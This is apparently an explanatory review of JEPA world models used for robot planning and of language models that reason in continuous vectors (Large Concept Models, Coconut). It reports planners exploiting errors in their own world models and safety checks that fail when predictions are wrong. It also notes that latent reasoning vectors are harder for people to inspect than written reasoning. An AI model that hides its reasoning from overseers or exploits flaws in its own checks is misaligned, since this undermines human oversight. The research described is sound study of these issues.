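The researchers also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three goal pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The software worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

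V-JEPA 2-AC planned each action in 16 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for Cosmos on the same graphics processor. It also considered ten times as many candidates per round, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. At these speeds, planning the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task would take V-JEPA 2-AC about 5 minutes and Cosmos 72 minutes. Cosmos may have failed partly because its search was so small, and Assran and colleagues believed that nobody had reported using it to control a robot before. Their comparison is strong evidence that predicting representations makes planning faster, but weaker evidence that generated video contains too little information to plan with.

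In this comparison, both planners looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. Larger movements were rare in the training data, so the model's predictions for them were less reliable. In one example, the action the planner rated best pointed in the right direction but was only half as long as it should have been. Frequent replanning can correct such errors because the robot can cover the remaining distance with another move.

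Assran and colleagues describe three limitations:

- **Camera position:** The model has to work out from the image which way "left" or "forward" is for the robot. If the robot's base is out of view, the image may not contain the answer. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked for all the experiments.
- **Horizon:** Prediction errors build up over long plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Without the intermediate pictures, the robot would have to plan far enough ahead to see that moving towards the cup helps to move the cup.
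- **Image goals:** Someone has to supply a picture of a result that doesn't exist yet. An instruction in words would often be easier.

### A smaller, faster planner

*LeWorldModel*, from March 2026, trains its encoder and predictor together, as PLDM does, but uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. PLDM's loss has seven terms and six adjustable weights, so testing every combination of five values for each weight would take 15,625 training runs. LeWorldModel's loss has only one weight that matters. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

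On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. Its lead over DINO-WM is two successes in 50 trials, but it plans about 48 times faster and finishes in under a second, because it describes a whole image with 192 numbers instead of a separate representation for each patch.

LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T fell to 86% when the researchers also trained it to reconstruct the image. This supports LeCun's view that an agent plans better if its model can ignore some visual detail. But DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated arm, a task with a more complex scene. DINO-WM and PLDM also did better in the easiest environment, two rooms joined by a door. Probes could read the agent's position from LeWorldModel's representation almost perfectly there, so its worse performance wasn't due to missing information.

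The goals in these tests were close to the starting points. The researchers took each starting point from a recording and used the image 25 time steps later as the goal, so they knew a short route existed. The agent then had 50 steps to reach the goal.

Success rates from different studies aren't comparable, even for the same model and task. DINO-WM scored 90% on Push-T in its own paper, 92% in *LeWorldModel* and 66% in the study by Terver and colleagues, who averaged over several late stages of training and used different settings.

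### Errors, encoders and body sense

Terver and colleagues wanted to know which design choices matter, so they changed one at a time. They point out that accurate predictions don't guarantee successful plans, though bad predictions certainly cause failures. If each prediction adds an error of at most δ, and the predictor magnifies earlier errors by a factor of at most Λ, the error after *H* steps can reach

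δ(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᴴ⁻¹)

With δ at 0.01 and Λ at 1.2, the limit on the error is 0.07 after 5 steps and 4.7 after 25. LeCun's complaint that errors compound in language models therefore also applies to his world models. With world models, the remedy is to replan from a new camera image before the error grows too large.

Another remedy is to train the predictor on its own predictions, so that it learns to recover from small errors. This makes single predictions slightly worse but reduces Λ. Training on two consecutive steps worked best in simple simulations, while six worked best for real robot recordings.

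Planners that used DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoders clearly beat those that used the JEPA encoders, V-JEPA or V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues think the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and the predictor can learn its motion more easily. They didn't test V-JEPA 2.1, which captures local detail much better.

Information about the robot's own joints also helped. Without it, a simulated arm got close to its goal and then moved back and forth, because the last small movement barely changed the image's representation. Larger networks helped only on real recordings.

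Terver and colleagues combined the best choices into a new planner. It beat DINO-WM in every environment, for example by 79% to 64% in the wall task, and beat V-JEPA 2-AC in two of three comparisons. But when they trained it on Droid and tested it in a photorealistic simulator without further training, it reached the right position in only 25% of trials and placed an object correctly in 31%.

### When a small distance is misleading

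An agent next to a wall may be a few centimetres from a goal on the other side but need to take a long route through the door to reach it. If the representation reflects what the scene looks like, the cost is already low, and the first steps towards the door raise it. An agent with a short planning horizon may therefore stay where it is.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, trained the encoder so that the distance between two representations reflects the number of steps between the situations. If s′ is the state that follows *s* in a recording and *g* is a goal that the agent hasn't yet reached, the distance *D* should satisfy

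D(s, g) ≈ 1 + γD(s′, g)

where γ is slightly below 1 and gives distant steps less weight. The loss favours the quicker routes in the data. A state 12 steps from the goal by way of the door now gets a distance of nearly 12, however thin the wall is.

The best version also let the distance from A to B differ from the distance from B to A. It succeeded in 71% and 96% of trials in two versions of a wall task and in 63% of trials in new mazes. A JEPA trained in roughly the same way as PLDM succeeded in 55%, 89% and 54%. With a symmetrical distance, the method did slightly worse than that JEPA in the mazes. Like LeCun's critic, the learned distance estimates a future cost, but the only cost here is the time it takes to reach the goal.

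In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), Hu, Dubost and colleagues also reshaped the representation so that distances would reflect progress on the task. They got higher success rates than LeWorldModel in manipulation and navigation.

### Longer tasks

H-JEPA's four levels predict 5, 10, 20 and 40 time steps at a time. Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded more often than a single-level planner and needed much less computation. They say this is because short subproblems are easier to search and the upper levels can measure progress without including details such as the position of a leg. Like FAIR's earlier hierarchical planner, H-JEPA doesn't need people to supply pictures of intermediate states.

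Another approach lets a trained policy handle the movements. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy trained to carry out complete skills, such as stacking one block on another, with a model like LeWorldModel that predicts the result of each skill in a single step. One prediction therefore covers 256 motor commands. In simulation, the system succeeded in more than 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills in a row. Performance fell on longer tasks, mainly because the search failed to find good plans.

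That version relied on labels and rules that people had written, including which skills are possible in each situation. The best version without labels was between half and three quarters as successful on tasks requiring two to five skills. Both versions received the exact positions of the blocks instead of camera images, which avoided much of the difficulty of perception.

### Generative world models and trained policies

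Agents in the Dreamer family instead learn a simulator, train a policy inside it by reinforcement learning, and then use the policy to act without the simulator. Dreamer 4 (2025), by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, does this for the video game Minecraft. The approach is closer to Mode-1 in LeCun's design, and it likewise gives up some flexibility for speed.

This difference makes a fair comparison hard to design. DINO-WM beat DreamerV3 in a test without rewards, but a test with rewards and plenty of practice would favour Dreamer. Dreamer's approach is older and also has a much longer record. Wang and colleagues report that DreamerV3 worked in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and that a related system learned on a real robot. Only 5 of the 163 systems in their survey were JEPAs, but the survey focused on generative models.

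Vision-language-action models are stronger competitors to world models for controlling robot arms. They work from written instructions, so they need neither a goal image nor a long search. Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, describe them as the state of the art in manipulation and cite Google's RT-2 and Physical Intelligence's π series. V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, a weaker model of this type, but we can't infer from that result how it would compare with the best ones.

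Driving offers a more direct comparison between planning and imitation. In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a JEPA planner the image that the car's camera recorded a few seconds later on a human-driven trip, and had it choose a path there. A real car wouldn't have this future image. The goals were 20 metres away on average, and the planner's best version chose paths that ended an average of 2.8 metres from them. It scored 72.9 out of 100 on a benchmark that combines safety and driving quality.

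A policy that imitated human drivers scored 80.2 without seeing the future. Its score rose to 85.4 when it used the part of the JEPA that compresses images. In this study, the JEPA was more useful as a source of representations for an ordinary policy than as a planner.

### How close is this to the agent of 2022?

According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), an agent built on LeCun's design can plan in new situations and switch tasks without retraining. V-JEPA 2-AC does this to some extent on a real robot arm, a substantial achievement for a design that was only a proposal in 2022. But the arm works on a tabletop, usually needs a picture of the goal and often fails with a box. It is still very far from being able to clear a dinner table as a 10-year-old can.

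Terver and colleagues also acknowledge that their predictors average over the possible outcomes, as with the ball that could roll left or right. This weakness didn't matter much in their tests because they had little randomness, but it would matter in a less predictable setting, such as a kitchen where a dog is moving around.

Like the hierarchical planners, nearly all the others minimise a distance to a goal and have no fixed drives or guardrails. Most of them score a plan only by its predicted final state. A plan that carries a cup safely around a lit candle therefore gets the same score as one that carries it through the flame, if the cup is predicted to end up in the same place and looking the same. V-JEPA 2-AC does limit the arm's movement to 13 centimetres per action, but the purpose is to keep the predictions reliable.

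The driving study suggests how much this omission can matter. The planner scored 86.5 when Zhu and colleagues left out the benchmark's safety terms and 72.9 when they included them. They note that their planning method "does not explicitly optimize for safety".

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a rare exception, a planner that can apply explicit physical rules. The planner's developers found that a representation can avoid collapse and still leave out physical facts the planner needs, so they trained the model to output those facts as well. The rules apply to these outputs. The extra training requires data that already includes measurements of the relevant quantities. A rule about keeping a cup away from a flame would likewise need a model that reliably outputs the flame's location.

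## When do the learned world models fail?

The planners succeeded mostly on problems that resembled their training recordings and had goals a few seconds away. Elsewhere they fail for three main reasons. The situation may be too different from the training data, small errors may build up over a long plan, or the planner may find actions that look good only because the model is wrong about what they will do.

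A short calculation shows why a low training error doesn't prevent such failures. Let c(p) be the true cost of a plan *p* and ĉ(p) the cost the model predicts, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the planner picks p̂ and the best plan is really p*, then

c(p̂) ≤ ĉ(p̂) + ε ≤ ĉ(p*) + ε ≤ c(p*) + 2ε

The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If ε is the largest error in predicted cost over all the plans it might consider, its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. But training reduces the average error on recorded actions rather than this maximum. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for JEPAs that also depends on the error for the worst action.

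### A change of colour

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, May 2026) introduced software for testing different world models under the same conditions. All five developers of LeWorldModel, including LeCun, took part, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate that model's weaknesses.

In the baseline comparison, the models trained on recordings of an expert doing Push-T, a block-pushing task. LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. These rates were almost the same as in LeWorldModel's original tests. A policy that only imitated the expert succeeded in 75%. On a second task, moving a cube with a simulated arm, the imitation policy succeeded in 84% of trials, which was better than LeWorldModel (72%) and PLDM (62%) and almost as good as DINO-WM (86%).

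The researchers then changed one feature of the Push-T scene at a time, without retraining the models:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
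| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

LeWorldModel scored 94% in the baseline test but only 50.8% in the robustness test before anything in the scene had changed. According to the appendices, both tests took their starting points and goals from recordings, as the original tests did, but the baseline test used recordings of the expert and the robustness test used recordings of an agent acting at random. The random actions probably left the agent and the block in positions that an expert seldom produces. The change of recordings alone therefore lowered LeWorldModel's score by about 43 percentage points, almost as much as the new canvas colour lowered it afterwards.

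LeWorldModel performed best with green backgrounds and those close to the original white, and much worse with strong reds, blues and purples. Because the target marker is green, Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

Maes and colleagues also checked whether prediction error explains which plans fail. For LeWorldModel and PLDM, they compared successful and failed plans on 256 recordings in each of four settings, ranging from the expert's training data to random behaviour in altered scenes. The error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. They concluded that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures, rather than the size of the error.

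Some plans succeed and others fail in the same setting. This may be partly because a planner needs the right ranking of plans more than accurate costs. Suppose two plans have true costs of 1.0 and 1.2. If the model overestimates both by 5, the planner still picks the better plan. If the model is right about the second plan but overestimates the first by 0.3, the planner picks the worse one, even though the model's average error is much smaller.

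### Familiar parts in new combinations

The colour test is arguably too hard, because these models' training data had no red backgrounds. That objection applies less to *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), whose tasks use only positions, angles and actions that are each common in the training recordings, but combine them in unusual ways. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block.

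The difficulty is that experts behave predictably. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. If π(s) is the expert's action in state *s* and f* gives the true next state, a model could learn

f(s, a) = f*(s, π(s))

and make no errors on the recordings while ignoring the action *a* completely. It would then predict that the agent will approach the block even when the planner asks what happens if it moves away. Nam and colleagues tested for this by keeping the state fixed and changing the action. LeWorldModel's internal response was weaker in the parts of each environment where the expert's behaviour was most uniform.

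The table gives success rates for four of the models. The Sensorimotor World Model resembles LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to work out which action led from one representation to the next. The last column is for a predictor that received the true positions and angles, so it didn't need an encoder.

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor World Model | Given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
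| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 74.0% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T: push the block to a different angle | 46.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 70.7% |
| Insert a peg (training task) | 26.7% | 35.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Extract the peg | 6.0% | 11.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |

The predictor that was given the true state solved Avoid-T every time, even though it learned from the same one-sided recordings. The expert's habits therefore can't fully explain why LeWorldModel failed there, and LeWorldModel's learned representation must be part of the cause. The Sensorimotor World Model's score of 85.3% also supports this, since the two models differ mainly in how their representations are trained.

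Tasks that involve contact are harder. Even with the true state, success fell from 92.7% to 70.7% on Stack-T and from 74.0% to 16.7% on extracting the peg. The effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the object, whereas a step to the left in open space has much the same effect everywhere.

### Errors that build up

In Terver and colleagues' formula, the upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of steps if the predictor passes errors on without magnifying them. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* finds that the upper bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be grows in roughly the same way.

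Nam and colleagues found that prediction errors on Push-T grew when the models made several predictions in a row. LeWorldModel's mean squared error was 0.0074 for one prediction, which covers five time steps, and 0.167 for five predictions in a row. Its root-mean-square error therefore grew nearly fivefold, while DINO-WM's grew about threefold.

Long predictions can also go wrong suddenly. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter generative world model on 200 simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, it sometimes predicted that the ball would jump back into play after a point. Such errors were most common in situations with little training data. On ten tasks the model had never seen, its predicted video was less accurate than repeating the last frame.

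### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

Searching longer can make a plan worse. Suppose every possible plan has a true cost of 10 and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 300 plans will have a predicted cost of about 7.1, and the best-looking of 9,000 about 6.2. The longer search has found a plan with a larger estimation error, but its true cost is still 10.

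*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of the search. The paper compares such plans to adversarial examples, which are images altered until a classifier confidently mislabels them. On the wall task, in which an agent has to find the door between two rooms, DINO-WM's plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one case, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

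Tian and colleagues traced much of this to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal.

The models also fail for reasons other than faulty data. Of 13 combinations of model, task and search method, seven failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. LeWorldModel failed on 47% of such problems when moving a two-jointed arm. The other six combinations failed on at most 8%, and DINO-WM failed on none in Push-T.

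Replanning can hide the problem, but it doesn't help when the agent can't undo its first mistake. With DINO-WM's original settings for the wall task, which stop each search after ten rounds and let the agent plan again, the agent succeeded 88% of the time by its second plan.

TD-MPC2, which normally learns by acting in its environment, succeeded in only 12% of Push-T trials when Maes and colleagues trained it on recordings alone. Its actions quickly led to states unlike any in the recordings, where they suspect its predictor was prone to errors. It worked well on other tasks when it could learn by acting, presumably because real outcomes corrected its mistakes.

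### What helps

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the wall task:

| Remedy | Success with a single search |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at the best round | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five predictors disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Fine-tune the model on corrected data | 82% |

Penalizing disagreement between separately trained predictors is a common way to account for uncertainty, because they tend to differ most where they had little data. But the penalty can't detect a mistake that all five predictors share.

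The round-trip check is Tian and colleagues' own method. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement between them. If the plan calls for 10 units of movement but the predicted states suggest 5, the difference is added to the plan's cost. The network estimates the total because these models predict one state for every five actions, and different sequences of five can lead to the same place.

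The check takes little extra time and doesn't require retraining the world model. It raised success from 64% to 79% on LeWorldModel's cube task, and from 56% to 94% for one search method on a model from Terver and colleagues. It didn't significantly improve the six combinations that had lost few problems, and for some of them success was lower with the check.

Broader data addresses the cause more directly. Hansen and Wang let their model explore ten unfamiliar tasks, choosing actions for which an internal signal predicted large errors. Its normalised score (maximum 1) rose from 0.276 with no data from these tasks to 0.325 after training on 50 exploratory recordings per task. Training on the same number of recordings by experts or human players gave 0.362, and training on all the data together gave 0.390. Random actions scored 0.118. Each score averages only three attempts per task, so the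 small differences are uncertain, but even the best result was far from 1.

Another approach is to train the model on the kinds of action sequences whose outcomes it would otherwise predict wrongly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) did this with synthetic data, including sequences altered to make the model fail. Planning with gradients then matched or beat the usual random search in a tenth of the time. The gain was mainly in speed, and the training covers only the kinds of failure that the researchers generate.

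Some researchers try to correct the world model while it runs. *MEND* (2026) looks for the parts of a predicted scene that seem wrong and moves them towards realistic values, or saves them for later training. *CriticJEPA* (2026) keeps the same world model but changes how a hierarchical planner generates and evaluates plans, and reports better control.

### Checks that rely on predictions

A guardrail that checks predicted states can fail when the predictions are wrong, as with the cup that slid off the wet table. A safety margin would help, but to set one, an engineer would need to know the largest prediction error for the plans that the search selects. That error can be much larger than the average error in training.

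A check also depends on how accurately the model represents the scene. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, Hansen and Wang's model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. A collision test would then use the wrong walls, even before the model predicted any steps.

It is also hard to tell which predictions to distrust. Hansen and Wang's signals correlated strongly with the error on recorded sequences (rank correlation about 0.80), but a planner's search favours plans whose predicted results look good. Tian and colleagues measured how often various scores rated a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. The rate for predicted cost was 51% on the wall task and 55% on the cube task. The best score based on predictions alone had rates of 56% and 63%.

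Many systems also provide little information that a check could use. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 163 systems in their survey let other software look up the state of individual objects or physical quantities while the model runs.

### Would larger models be more robust?

One reply is that most of these models are small and learned from narrow data, so larger ones with broader training might not have the same weaknesses. Pretraining does seem to help with perception. Hansen and Wang compared their own image compressor with Wan 2.1's, which had learned from far more data. On the ten unfamiliar tasks, the quality of their compressor's reconstructions dropped from 38.3 to 17.3 decibels, so the typical pixel error was about 11 times as large, while the quality of Wan 2.1's stayed at about 36.5. After training on the new tasks, their compressor was again slightly better than Wan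 2.1's.

The evidence from planning is mixed. In Maes and colleagues' test, changing the colour of the agent or the block barely affected DINO-WM, which has a pretrained encoder. But its success rate was only 20% before the change, so it could not have fallen far. In Nam and colleagues' tests, its success rate rose from 60.0% to 88.7% when the task changed from moving a cube to moving the arm without disturbing the cube, but it was only 11.3% on Avoid-T.

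A better encoder probably won't be enough, because none of the eight models that Nam and colleagues tested, even those given the true state, extracted the peg more than about 25% of the time. The predictor has to learn what happens on contact, and pretraining on photographs doesn't teach it that. A larger predictor might, but Hansen and Wang didn't test models with billions of parameters, and Maes and colleagues list the effect of scale as an open question. A proper test of scale would also train the predictor on far more varied actions. Recordings of those actions are much harder to collect than photographs, especially when they have to include the mistakes that experts avoid.

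## Can a language model think in concepts or continuous states instead of words?

Researchers have also tried to make language models predict representations instead of words. FAIR published two such designs in December 2024. A Large Concept Model (LCM) turns each sentence into a vector and predicts the vector of the next sentence. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", reads and writes ordinary tokens but reasons in vectors that it never turns into words. These vectors are much harder for people to check than written reasoning. Both designs work, but neither has matched ordinary language models across a broad range of tasks.

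### One vector per sentence

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) argued that a model should plan its text at the level of ideas, which they call concepts. Their example was a researcher who gives the same talk twice in different words, and perhaps in a different language, but presents the same ideas in the same order. In practice, they treated each sentence as one concept.

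The LCM uses the encoder and decoder from *SONAR* (2023), which made them freely available. The encoder compresses a sentence into one vector of fixed length, and the decoder turns the vector back into text. SONAR's training included translation between English and 200 languages, so a sentence and its translation should have similar vectors. The LCM takes the vectors of all the sentences so far as input and predicts the next sentence's vector, while the encoder and decoder stay frozen.

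Representing each sentence as one vector makes the input much shorter. A transformer compares every item in its input with every other, so a document of 3,000 tokens requires about 9 million comparisons. If the sentences average 20 tokens, the same document becomes 150 vectors and requires about 22,500 comparisons.

### Regression, diffusion and quantisation

The simplest version, Base-LCM, is trained to minimise the squared distance between its predicted vector and the vector of the real next sentence. After "Maria opened the letter", the next sentence might be "She smiled" or "She began to cry". The model learns to predict a point between the two, as with the ball that could roll left or right, and that point may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

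Diffusion models, which many image generators use, can instead pick one of the possibilities. During training, the software mixes random noise ε into the vector x⁰ of the real next sentence:

xₜ = αₜx⁰ + σₜε, where αₜ² + σₜ² = 1

If the vector were the single number 2, with α = 0.6, σ = 0.8 and ε = −1, the noisy version would be 0.4. The network receives the 0.4 and the earlier sentences, and learns to recover the 2. To write a new sentence, it starts from random noise and removes it over 40 steps. One starting point might lead to "She smiled" and another to "She began to cry". The One-Tower version uses one network to both read the context and remove the noise, while the Two-Tower version uses a separate network for each task.

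Quantisation replaces the vector with a series of choices from fixed lists, much as 7.3 can be built from 7 plus 0.25 plus 0.05. Barrault and colleagues used 64 lists of 8,192 vectors each. One variant chooses entries the way a language model chooses tokens, while the other predicts the remaining part of the vector and selects an entry close to it.

Each version had about 1.6 billion parameters, and the researchers trained an ordinary language model of similar size on the same data. They then fine-tuned all the models to write stories. They scored the stories with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording follows a reference text, with a maximum of 100, and had another model rate coherence from 0 to 1.

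| Model | Distance from the real next sentence, web text | ROUGE-L, stories | Coherence, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| One-Tower diffusion | 0.279 | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Two-Tower diffusion | 0.265 | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| Quantised, predicting vectors | 0.279 | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| Quantised, choosing entries | 0.270 | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary language model | – | 34.9 | 0.98 |

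Base-LCM's predictions were the closest to the real sentences, but it wrote by far the worst stories, as one would expect from a model that predicts averages. The diffusion models wrote much better stories, though still slightly worse than the ordinary language model's.

### Summaries in many languages

Barrault and colleagues enlarged the Two-Tower model to seven billion parameters and trained it on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 142 billion sentences. They compared it with three language models of similar size, again using ROUGE-L:

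| Task | LCM | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise news (CNN/DailyMail) | 36.5 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Summarise news in a sentence (XSum) | 23.7 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| Cut long documents to 5% of their length | 26.9 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 25.2 |
| Expand a CNN/DailyMail summary | 30.9 | 37.8 | 34.2 | 35.5 |

The LCM did best on short news summaries but fell well behind Llama on longer texts, where planning in concepts should have helped most. Its sentences were also less fluent. An automatic grammar grader scored its CNN/DailyMail summaries 0.77 and Llama's 0.97. Barrault and colleagues point out that human-written summaries scored 0.85, below the language models, so the grader may be biased towards machine-written text. On XSum, however, the human summaries scored 0.99 and the LCM's 0.68.

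The multilingual results are more impressive. The LCM was trained only on English, but it could summarise news in any language that SONAR supports. It averaged 20.2 across the six languages in the test that Llama officially supports, compared with Llama's 19.7. It also scored above 20 in Burmese, Hausa and Welsh, and 30.4 in Vietnamese. Much of this ability comes from SONAR, which had already learned these languages.

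Barrault and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses. SONAR was trained on fairly short sentences, and a little noise in the vector of a web link, a number or a technical phrase can completely change the decoded text. Most sentences occur only once in a collection of text, whereas the same tokens recur often in a language model's training data. Ordinary training also teaches a model to rank the right token above all others, a comparison that diffusion lacks and that the researchers consider important for code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They expected that matching the leading language models would require more than 70 billion parameters, among other things.

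*using base lcm to monitor llms* reports that Meta released the training code but no trained model, so its researchers had to train their own. Later designs have moved back towards tokens. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) still predicts sentence vectors, but its loss is based on the probability the decoder assigns to the correct tokens. This removes the need for diffusion, and models with up to 1.3 billion parameters produced competitive text. Its developers say the design adds no fundamentally new abilities.

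The model in *Dynamic Large Concept Models* learns where each concept begins and ends instead of treating each sentence as a concept. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.69% across 12 tests, with about 34% less computation when the model is in use. Sentence encoders have improved too. The model in *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) makes fewer mistakes than SONAR when matching sentences to their English translations. For Standard Arabic, the error rate fell from 6.8% to 2.4%.

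### Reasoning without writing

Coconut keeps the tokens in the question and answer but removes them from the reasoning in between. At each position, a language model calculates a vector called the last hidden state, *h*, which it normally uses to choose a token. The embedding of that token, e(token), then becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skipped the choice of token and fed the hidden state straight back:

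- **Written reasoning:** next input = e(token chosen using hₜ)
- **Coconut:** next input = hₜ

The returned vector, called a continuous thought, can carry information that a single word would lose, such as a near tie between two possible next steps.

An ordinary model hasn't learned to use such inputs, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages. Suppose the problem is "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?"

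1. The model first learns from the full solution, "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7", followed by the answer.
2. Two continuous thoughts then replace "3 × 4 = 12", and the model learns to write the rest.
3. Four thoughts replace both steps, and the model learns to write only the answer.

The loss covers only the remaining words, so the thoughts don't have to store the deleted steps as long as they help the model predict what follows. Training is slow because the model must calculate each thought before it can start the next.

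Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains school arithmetic, while ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories. ProsQA is harder because it has more dead ends. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens generated. A pause token is a fixed filler that gives the model extra computation but doesn't carry the last hidden state forward.

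| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Answer only, no stages | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
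| Coconut without stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 percentage points higher than written reasoning, with fewer than a third of the tokens. But a model trained through the same stages without continuous thoughts did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from the training schedule. The thoughts themselves helped most in arithmetic, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than pause tokens but almost 9 points lower than written reasoning.

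### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut did well on ProsQA because a continuous thought might hold several paths at once and let the model drop the bad ones later. Someone who writes out a solution has to choose one path at a time and go back if it fails.

To look for this, they interrupted the model after one or two thoughts and made it continue in words. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories, including "lempus" and "grimpus". After one thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", so it had evidently not settled on "lempus" after the first thought.

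Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can search in this way. Their problem is to decide which of two places can be reached from a starting point along one-way roads. If V_c is the set of places within *c* steps of the start, and u_v is the vector for place *v*, then thought number *c* is

(1 / √|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every *v* in V_c

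Suppose roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. The first thought is (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3, and the second is (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/√5. If the question is whether A leads to E or F, the model compares the second thought with u_E and u_F. The match is 1/√5, about 0.45, for E and zero for F.

The number of thoughts needed depends on the longest of the shortest routes between places. If there are 100 places and that route has 10 steps, about ten thoughts are enough. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places, which is 10,000 here. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues list this as future work. Their construction also gives every token in the vocabulary its own independent direction, which requires very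 long vectors.

In one experiment, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts solved nearly all the ProsQA puzzles it was given. With written reasoning, the same network solved about 75% and a 12-layer network solved 83%. When the two-layer model produced its first continuous thought, its attention to links leading out of nodes it had already reached in the puzzle's graph averaged 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. It learned to spread its attention this way even though each training example showed only one correct path.

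This is good evidence of parallel search in a small network trained from scratch for one kind of puzzle. It doesn't show that GPT-2 searched the same way in the original experiment, where it could solve almost all the puzzles without thoughts.

### Do the thoughts do the work?

A spread of probabilities could also come from a model that is unsure. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) therefore compares Coconut with a model that has the same training stages and the same number of slots for thoughts, but no feedback from one thought to the next. If both models show a pattern that looks like search, the pattern isn't evidence that the feedback caused it. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) similarly argues that latent reasoning about chess depends on the network's trained weights, not on using the thoughts as a scratchpad.

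In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When Llama 3 8B received written reasoning from another question, its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With swapped continuous thoughts, its accuracy stayed at about 61%. Across four models, swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75% of the answers, while swapping continuous thoughts changed 8% to 23%.

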